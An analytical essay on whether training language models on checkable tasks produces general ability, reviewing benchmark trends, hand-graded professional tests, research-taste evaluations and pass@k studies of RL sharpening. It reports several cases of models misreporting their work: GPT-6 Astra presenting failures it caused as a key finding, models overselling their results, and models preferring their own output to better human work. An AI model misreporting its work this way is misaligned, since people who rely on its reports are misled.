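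"Open-ended" here means the engineer starts without a clear specification and isn't sure what the answer looks like. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the cause in about two hours and confirmed a fix. Nobody had told it how to proceed, but it could easily check whether a job still crashed. If many of the tasks are like this one, the success rate is better evidence of how Claude handles unclear problems with recognizable solutions than of how it handles work such as writing a novel.

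Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model in 51% of cases and those of the best April 2026 model in 64%. Because the sample is small, each figure has a margin of error of more than eight points. The choice of moments also favored the models, because the researcher had gone wrong in every one. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore better evidence that newer models have improved than that they match researchers.

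In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, so the agents had a number to improve. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale production models.

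These results show that models are improving at work with a less definite goal than a mathematics problem, but they don't establish that training on checkable tasks is the reason, because the essay doesn't disclose how Anthropic trained the models. The company may have trained them directly on open-ended work, using people or other models as judges. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude remains much weaker at choosing goals, and that it is "genuinely unclear" whether current methods can fix this. It suggests that models may acquire research taste as they acquired other qualitative skills, such as explaining why a joke is funny, but it offers no measurements to support the analogy.

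### The argument as three premises

The case for the bet can be put as three premises:

1. Some strategies that models learn on checkable tasks do not depend on the subject.
2. Open-ended work contains many steps that can be checked.
3. An agent that is competent enough to be deployed can learn what it still lacks from real work.

Researchers can test whether strategies carry over from one subject to another by training a model on the first and measuring it on the second, and several groups have done so with small models. Strategies likely to carry over include trying a different approach after a failure and checking a result before relying on it. Such habits may carry over better than insight does. Alexander Wei said that OpenAI's Olympiad model was better at problems that need many small steps than at those that need a leap.

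Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei* that more things are verifiable than one might think, if one counts the components of larger tasks. Researchers could measure how many more by breaking real jobs into their parts. But the argument also depends on good parts adding up to a good whole, and often they don't. For example, an editor can check every date and plot detail in a novel, and the novel may still not be worth reading.

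Learning from deployment has the least evidence. In his June essay, Patel imagines how it might work by the end of 2027. An agent works alongside someone for a week, and if that person gives it a thumbs up, the company trains the underlying model on what the agent learned. The company might use on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model without the week's context to make the same predictions as the model that has it. This method needs no automatic check, and it gives the model information about every token, whereas RLVR gives one score for a whole attempt. However, it can only pass on what the agent learned during the week, including any wrong lessons the user missed.

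Current systems that learn from their users do something much simpler. The code editor Cursor trains its autocomplete model on more than 400 million requests a day, but always for one task, predicting which suggested edits people will accept. Patel says nobody has yet seen a model learn different things for different users this way, because one person's sessions provide too little data.

If agents could learn on the job, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would only have to make them useful enough to employ. Each round of real work could then prepare them for similar tasks. RLVR would be more likely to lead to general ability this way, but much of that ability would come from experience after release rather than from training on checkable tasks.

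### Patel's doubts about long tasks

In June, Patel called it an open question whether RLVR could produce such general ability by itself. To illustrate how general the ability would have to be, he imagined placing a trained model in Texas politics in 1948, where it would have to know better than Lyndon Johnson how Johnson could win a Senate seat, and advise him accordingly. The model would have to learn that skill from practice on other tasks.

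Amodei explained that models tend to do worse with long contexts because a company may train them on short contexts and then serve them with long ones. Patel inferred that training on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, so he questioned whether practice on office tasks could prepare it to build a business from nothing. He added that he might be reading too much into the remark.

The inference is weak. A model might handle long texts badly because it has never seen so many tokens at once, even if its ability to plan carries over well. The growth in task length is inconclusive too. Anthropic reports that its models went from four-minute software tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour ones two years later, but it may also have trained them on longer tasks. A better test would be to train models only on short tasks and measure how their success falls as the tasks get longer.

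### A different route to general ability

Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

One of his reasons was that AI had gone from struggling with high-school contests to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in about two years. Another was evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in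 February.

Patel also argued that AI research suits current models better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so settling conjectures is only part of their goal. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, which they can test by experiment. He agreed with Ord that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. But AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and he thought it could advance AI research without it too.

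The companies are betting that skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work within the same model, which Patel had doubted in June. In his new argument, general ability would come from better training methods. Models would have to become very good at AI research, a largely checkable field, and discover those methods for training their successors. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still described current models as worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. But he pointed out that methods often spread well beyond their first use. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and they first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code.

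Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel replied that good measures exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. These tests would be hard to pass by memorizing answers. But a company relying on them would still be assuming that better scores bring better performance on work it can't measure, the assumption Wu questioned.

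Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts another part of the argument. Patel (2026) hosted a discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They differed mainly over whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of computing power and little new real-world data. Erdil put the chance of such a long-lasting feedback loop within three years at 10–20%, because he thought the evidence was too limited to support a higher figure. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but he expected AI's abilities to broaden before then. By the end of 2027, he expected it to beat any game on Steam, the online video game store, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

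## Whether measured gains were concentrated in checkable tasks

The two views predict different test results. If progress follows what developers can check, models should have started improving faster at mathematics and programming when reasoning models arrived, and kept improving at roughly the same pace on other work. If training on checkable tasks builds general ability, other skills should also have started improving faster, perhaps after a delay. Test results can show where leading commercial models improved, but companies disclose too little about training for outsiders to tell why.

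Much of the evidence people cite does not even show where the gains occurred. Today's models are better at writing code than at proposing research, but they may always have been, and both skills may be improving at the same rate. Showing that gains went mainly to checkable work requires measuring performance on both kinds of work at several dates. Few people have done this for work that needs human graders.

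### A faster pace on three measures out of four

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for changes of pace in four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score;
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts as the same amount of progress;
- a mathematics index, which covers several sets of problems, from school competitions to the much harder FrontierMath;
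- an index of results on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems.

The sets of mathematics problems differ in difficulty, so an average of the percentages would mean little. Epoch instead estimated an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty b and a sharpness a for each question, so that the model's chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

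A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. When a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance. A question with a larger a separates strong models from weak ones more sharply. The formula puts models on one scale even if they were given different tests.

Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Flexible curves tend to fit past data well whether or not they are right, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, compared the curve's forecast with the next six months of results, then added one more data point and repeated.

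On the first three measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up. The best predictor across all three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On any single measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate. It also points out that, within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began writing out their working, and companies used more computing power on each answer. Any or all of these changes could have caused the speed-up.

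The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The study therefore shows the faster progress on checkable work that the first view predicts, but it has no measure of hard-to-check work for comparison.

Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, did not speed up, and a single straight line predicted it best. But WeirdML is also easy to check, because software can measure how accurate the model's program is. Checkability alone therefore can't explain where progress sped up. Epoch suggests that WeirdML differs because it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on those conditions in recent reinforcement learning. This fits Karpathy's remark that users depend on what the labs choose to train on. It also fits Greenblatt's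 argument about self-checking, since a model with five attempts has few chances to test and repair its program.

Another explanation is that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change of pace. *WeirdML Time Horizons* tries to put the results on METR's scale, which would make comparison easier. But nobody knows how long people take on these tasks, so it relies on language models' estimates.

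Models' scores in mathematics and programming do not always rise together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch's index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Answers in both subjects are easy to check, so the difference presumably comes from what each company trained on and how.

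The gains also extend beyond those two subjects. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models now win more than nine in ten runs of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at its base difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models struggled to beat it. But a win is as easy to check as a numerical answer, so this result doesn't show gains outside checkable tasks.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot establish how much better one is than another, which is a further weakness in claims about acceleration. A small difference in score might reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse. If this is right, "two to three times as fast" depends on the units. Stretching the top of a scale makes a steady trend look like an accelerating one, and compressing it does the opposite.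 Epoch's method can find the best curve on a given scale but cannot show that the scale is right, and the WeirdML trend may look steady partly because of how its index spaces the scores.

### Tests and human reviewers on the same code

One way to avoid the problem of units is to grade the same work in two ways. For its 2025 *Research Update*, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real requests from two large open-source software projects, each of which had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. One request was for a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in half, and the original developer had written 26 tests for it. METR ran the developers' tests, which the model had never seen, on the model's solutions. Researchers then read a sample of the solutions and judged whether the project could accept them without changes.

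The model passed the tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the 15 solutions that the researchers read was good enough to accept. The reviewers found these faults:

| Fault | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
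| Other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Solutions that passed the tests were much better than those that failed at what the tests covered, but little better at anything else. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing solution, about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole job. METR connected this with a puzzling result from its earlier randomized trial. Experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though many of their tasks took about an hour, which was roughly Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. They may have been slower partly because they spent time fixing things that no test measures.

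Four passing solutions are a small sample. Even if projects could accept half of all passing solutions, all four would be unacceptable one time in 16. The reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers, both projects have unusually strict standards, and METR ran the model with fairly basic software. The study also compares graders at only one date. METR noted that models were making decent partial progress on documentation and style, and that these could be improving as fast as the core code while lagging behind it.

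Later results suggest that they did improve. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a brief summary of METR's research, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a standard benchmark of software repairs. The coding company Cognition has since built a benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, that grades a change on whether a project's maintainer would accept it into the project. It launched in October 2026, and in November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best in its comparison.

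The projects, tasks and graders all differ, so the move from none of 15 to about half is not a proper trend. It is still evidence against the idea that models improved only at passing unit tests. But some of the improvement may have come from training directly on maintainers' standards. Once a company can turn those standards into a score, developers can train models on it, and better documentation is then no longer a sign that skill has carried over from checkable tasks.

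### Professional work graded by hand

Software has unusually many agreed standards. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on a wider range of work, using jobs from their own organization and the rubrics they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Mantell and Stewart report that the October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

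Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse at tasks that required judgment or noticing patterns in examples. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with more information than a reader could absorb. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

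In November the group tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that again none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the ECI, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

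That 17-point difference is some evidence against the view that skill at checkable tasks reliably leads to general ability. If it did, two models with nearly equal benchmark scores should do about equally well at ordinary office work. Something the index doesn't measure must separate them, perhaps the examples each company collected or how it used human and AI judges in training. However, with so few tasks, two or three bad results could account for much of the gap.

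The two rounds also provide weak evidence of fast progress on work that people graded by hand. If the tasks and rubrics stayed the same, the best Claude model gained 17 points within about a month. Epoch's scores may understate long-run progress, because removing tasks that models have mastered keeps scores low. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

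Low scores on professional work don't always reflect poor judgment. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, the best agent tested automated 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5, now an old model, automated 1.7%. Work below a professional standard accounted for 45.6% of the failures, but another 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. A program could catch many of these file faults, so training on automatically checked tasks might remove them without improving the model's judgment.

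There is much less evidence of this quality for writing. Epoch's short research articles are a narrow case because they must be accurate and follow a house style. They are a poor guide to whether models have become better at writing novels, the example Amodei gave when describing his doubts about hard-to-verify tasks.

Data from inside AI companies may point to a larger gap between benchmarks and real work than the factor of two or three that Greenblatt had guessed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work with estimates that convert models' ECI scores to METR's scale. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict. But the benchmark figures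 are projections, and real projects differ from test tasks in many ways besides grading, such as unclear instructions.

### Research judgment

The two views differ most in their consequences for research, because much of it has no quick check and it is the work AI companies most want to automate. In METR's latest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

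Models still did badly on some of those tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

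*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated one part of research judgment, the ability to choose experiments and interpret their results. It used eight new AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The tested model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so being a better programmer gave a model no advantage. Each run had up to 40 hours on one H100 AI processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

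The main measure is a multiplier, the ratio of the expert's processor time to the model's for the same result. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs. The multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

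Progress sped up nearly fivefold on the first measure but stayed steady on a second measure from the same runs. For the second, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models' final results with the experts' results, whatever the time taken. That ratio doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period since 2023.

A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose every doubling of processor time adds the same number of points, c, to a score. A model that finishes c points ahead of the expert matched the expert's final score in half the time, and one that finishes 2c ahead matched it in a quarter of the time. In general, a lead of d points gives a multiplier of 2^(d/c). If final scores grow by a constant percentage each year, each year adds more points than the last, so the multiplier doubles faster and faster even though the models' rate of improvement stays the same. Real learning curves are messier,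 and this example would produce a gradual speed-up, not the sudden one that Jaffe and Sherburn fitted. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the three-month figure as proof that judgment itself accelerated.

TasteVal also tests hard-to-check work less than its subject suggests. Nobody can reliably grade an experimental plan by reading it, but Jaffe and Sherburn used a program to score each plan's results. They acknowledge designing the tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback. A model could see a score for each submission before planning its next experiment. The results are good evidence that models have improved at judgment when they are trying to improve a known score. TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste.

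Results are worse for judgments that can't be checked against a score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements, and revise their ratings if they wished. Baig and colleagues used the final ratings to build 92 pairs of proposals with a clear preference. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points because there were so few pairs. Its score was therefore barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

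In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, and compared them with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models matched the research communities in broad direction but fell far behind on concrete approaches and on the expected success of their ideas. Similarity to published work is an imperfect standard, because an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly. Still, the result resembles that of Epoch's test, in which models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

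Greenblatt's experience of using models fits these weaker results. He said they showed poor judgment on research that is hard to check and oversold what they had achieved. This is one person's impression, but GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment is a documented case of the same fault. It also suggests how models could do so well on TasteVal, where a model that overrated its idea would soon see a disappointing score and could change course. Without such a score, an inflated conclusion stays in the report until a person notices it, which requires redoing some of the work.

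### Partial progress and the cost of measuring it

METR found that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful, but this measure can easily hide improvement. Graders would presumably also have found no useful evaluations among those designed by much weaker models. A chart of the two results would be flat, even though METR had other evidence that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks.

Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose that a piece of work must meet 14 requirements, and that a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the rest. The chance of meeting all of them is that probability multiplied by itself 14 times:

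| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 70% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

A rise from 50% to 80% on each requirement would be a large gain, but someone who tried the better model three times would most likely see it fail every time. A smaller rise, from 90% to 99%, would look like a breakthrough.

Twelve OpenAI models tried to reproduce a debate experiment, and a correct version had to meet 14 requirements. GPT-3 started writing the digit classifier, but its output soon strayed from the task. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hardest parts. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a real search through the debaters' possible moves, though only in one of its three attempts. Most of GPT-5's attempts succeeded, as did all three of GPT-5.6's.

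Counting the requirements a model meets can also mislead. Hong and colleagues caution that a score of 65% on a rubric does not mean models are 65% of the way to automating the job, because they may be meeting the easier requirements first. For instance, listing research directions earns points but is easier than designing an experiment that someone could run. A rubric can also omit the qualities that make the work valuable. METR's estimate of repair time avoids some of these problems because it weights each fault by how long a person would take to fix it, but METR's reviewers could only guess at those times.

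Evidence is also scarce because it is expensive to collect. Even for checkable tasks, researchers need people to attempt the same work for comparison. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of human labor and easily cost over $1 million. Hard-to-check tasks also need expert graders, who must read every new model's output, whereas an answer key can be reused for each new model at almost no extra cost.

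Researchers also tend to leave out the work that is hardest to judge. Baig and colleagues reached 77% agreement partly by keeping only judgments that the researchers were very confident in. This makes the benchmark more reliable, but it removes the proposals that experienced people disagree about, which are among the least checkable. Wei observed the same tendency in benchmarks generally.

A study like Epoch's needs a long record of results, and for these reasons such records exist mainly for checkable tasks. Epoch could compare eight curves on its capabilities index because that index has results going back to 2022. Epoch's hand-graded test has had only two rounds, about a month apart, with six models in each.

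## Pass@k evidence that training sharpens existing abilities

Reasoning models answer more benchmark questions correctly than earlier models did, but the scores don't show whether training taught them to solve problems they could never solve before or made them more consistent at problems they already solved occasionally. Researchers call the second effect sharpening. If training mostly sharpens, developers should expect large gains on tasks where the base model sometimes succeeds and little gain on tasks where it always fails.

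The main evidence for sharpening comes from experiments that give a trained model and its base model many attempts at each problem. Researchers need access to both models, so they use open ones, mostly with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The results may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

### Counting successes over many attempts

Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once in k attempts.

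Researchers don't know p, so they sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Their estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. Suppose a model gives 8 answers and 2 are correct. Of the 70 possible sets of four answers, 15 miss both correct ones, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. Using the observed success rate of 2/8 in the simpler formula would give 0.68. The simpler formula gives estimates that are too low on average, whereas counting sets gives an unbiased estimate, meaning its errors average out to zero. Researchers then average the estimates over all the problems in a test.

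Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Imagine a test with two problems. A base model solves one with probability 0.30 and the other with probability 0.02. After training, it solves the easier problem with probability 0.90 and never solves the harder one. The averages are:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
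| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, the trained model is almost three times as accurate as the base model. The base model overtakes it at the seventh attempt and has almost certainly solved both problems by the 256th.

The zero in this example is a simplification. A language model gives every token some probability, so no answer is impossible. Researchers therefore have to treat an answer as out of reach if it doesn't appear in a fixed number of samples. If a model fails 256 times in a row, they can be 95% confident only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%.

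### The base model catches up

The dispute began in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Other groups had already trained versions of these models with GRPO, mostly on GSM8K and MATH. The tests ranged from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. Yue and colleagues also compared models before and after reinforcement learning on programming problems and on geometry problems with diagrams, but the models in those comparisons had already learned to follow instructions before the reinforcement learning began.

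Each answer could be up to 16,384 tokens long. The sampling temperature was 0.6, which makes already likely tokens more likely to be chosen, and a "top-p" setting of 0.95 excluded the least likely tokens at each step. Both versions of a model received the same prompt, with no worked examples. The largest k ranged from 128 to 1,024, depending on the test.

The trained models led at small k, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Two trained models known for strong AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and still lost the lead. The programming and geometry tests gave the same pattern. (The DeepSeekMath team had noticed something similar in 2024, with one model and two mathematics tests.)

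Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, using 2,000 problems from a collection of olympiad-level mathematics and testing it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
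| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, accuracy rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on new problems, and coverage of the new problems fell by more than 4 points.

Their explanation starts from the number of possible texts, which is so large that a model choosing tokens at random would almost never produce a correct solution. The model therefore depends on patterns from its earlier training to produce anything worth rewarding, but those patterns also limit the solutions it samples. Most departures from them produce nonsense and earn no reward, so training pushes the model back towards familiar solutions. When all the samples for a problem are wrong, GRPO has no correct answer to reinforce.

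However, base models don't always score higher at large k. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. At k = 256, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model, at 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. This is close to a tie, since there was so little room left to improve, but it contradicts their broader statement that base models consistently score higher.

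On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. This fits the sharpening account, but faulty reasoning can also reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and reached the answer through correct reasoning at least once on 24 of them. The trained model did so on 23 of 25. For the AIME, they first removed 12 problems whose answers the model could occasionally guess without any working. Of the remaining problems that each model rarely solved, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six.

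Yue and colleagues also used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a response of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens) )

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compares a base model with its trained version using perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. The study sampled 16 responses from each version to each of two AIME problems. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses was about as low as on its own most typical responses. The study concluded that the base model could already have produced the trained model's reasoning.

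This is the weakest part of their case, because it rests on only two problems and because an average over tokens can hide a rare but decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains ten tokens to which the base model gives a probability of 1% each. Its perplexity is only about 5% higher than if the base model were certain of those ten tokens, but the whole solution is 10^20 times less likely.

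Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every k. Distillation can teach a model methods it would never have tried, whereas RLVR can only reward what the model itself produces. R1 had learned much of its skill through reinforcement learning, but its base model was almost a hundred times larger than the Qwen model. The result therefore shows that R1's solutions contained something new to the small model, but not that they would have been new to R1's own base model.

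This evidence all concerns open models from 2025. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a trained model overtake its base model at large k, and suggested that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might help. Researchers were still divided in 2026. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a growing body of work supporting sharpening, as well as arguments from other studies that RLVR can produce new combinations of skills. Some groups have also reported wider coverage after prolonged training or training on a planned sequence of tasks.

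### Questions gained and lost

An average can stay the same while the model solves different questions. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore compared base and trained models question by question. They first published the work in July 2025 and have since revised it. A question counts as solved if at least one answer passes the check, within a budget of up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. Their tests covered mathematics, programming, science, factual questions and logic puzzles:

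| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-v2, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model may solve a question in one run of several thousand attempts and miss it in the next. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so ProRL's 175 losses against 48 gains are strong evidence of a real decline. Phi-4's split of 23 to 16 is not strong evidence, because a fair coin tossed 39 times would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

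Training mostly improved reliability on questions the base model could already solve. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, ProRL's first attempt was right 96% of the time and its base model's 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of the questions with one attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model had solved 40% and ProRL only 30%. ProRL did solve some questions that the base model could not, and 39 of these 48 gains were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts tested.

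Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation more fairly, by training two copies of the same Qwen model on the same problems. They trained one copy to imitate written solutions and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts, the imitating copy solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six tests, while the DAPO copy solved fewer than the base model on four. On Minerva, the DAPO copy was ahead with one attempt, by 40.8% to 36.0%, but with 256 attempts it reached 55.2%, against 66.9% for the imitating copy and 63.2% for the base model.

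In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) found a similar contrast inside small models. They traced which attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, contributed to an answer. Imitation brought many more heads into use, and most stayed in use. GRPO brought in only a few and dropped those that didn't increase the reward. It is hard to draw firm conclusions about ability from these patterns, because switching off some of the newly active heads in a distilled 7-billion-parameter model raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 40.0% to 53.3%.

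### Rewards that carry no information

If training only brings out what a model can already do, it might not need accurate rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by replacing the correct reward with increasingly poor ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The gains after 300 steps were:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
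|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (each response had a 50% chance of a reward) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

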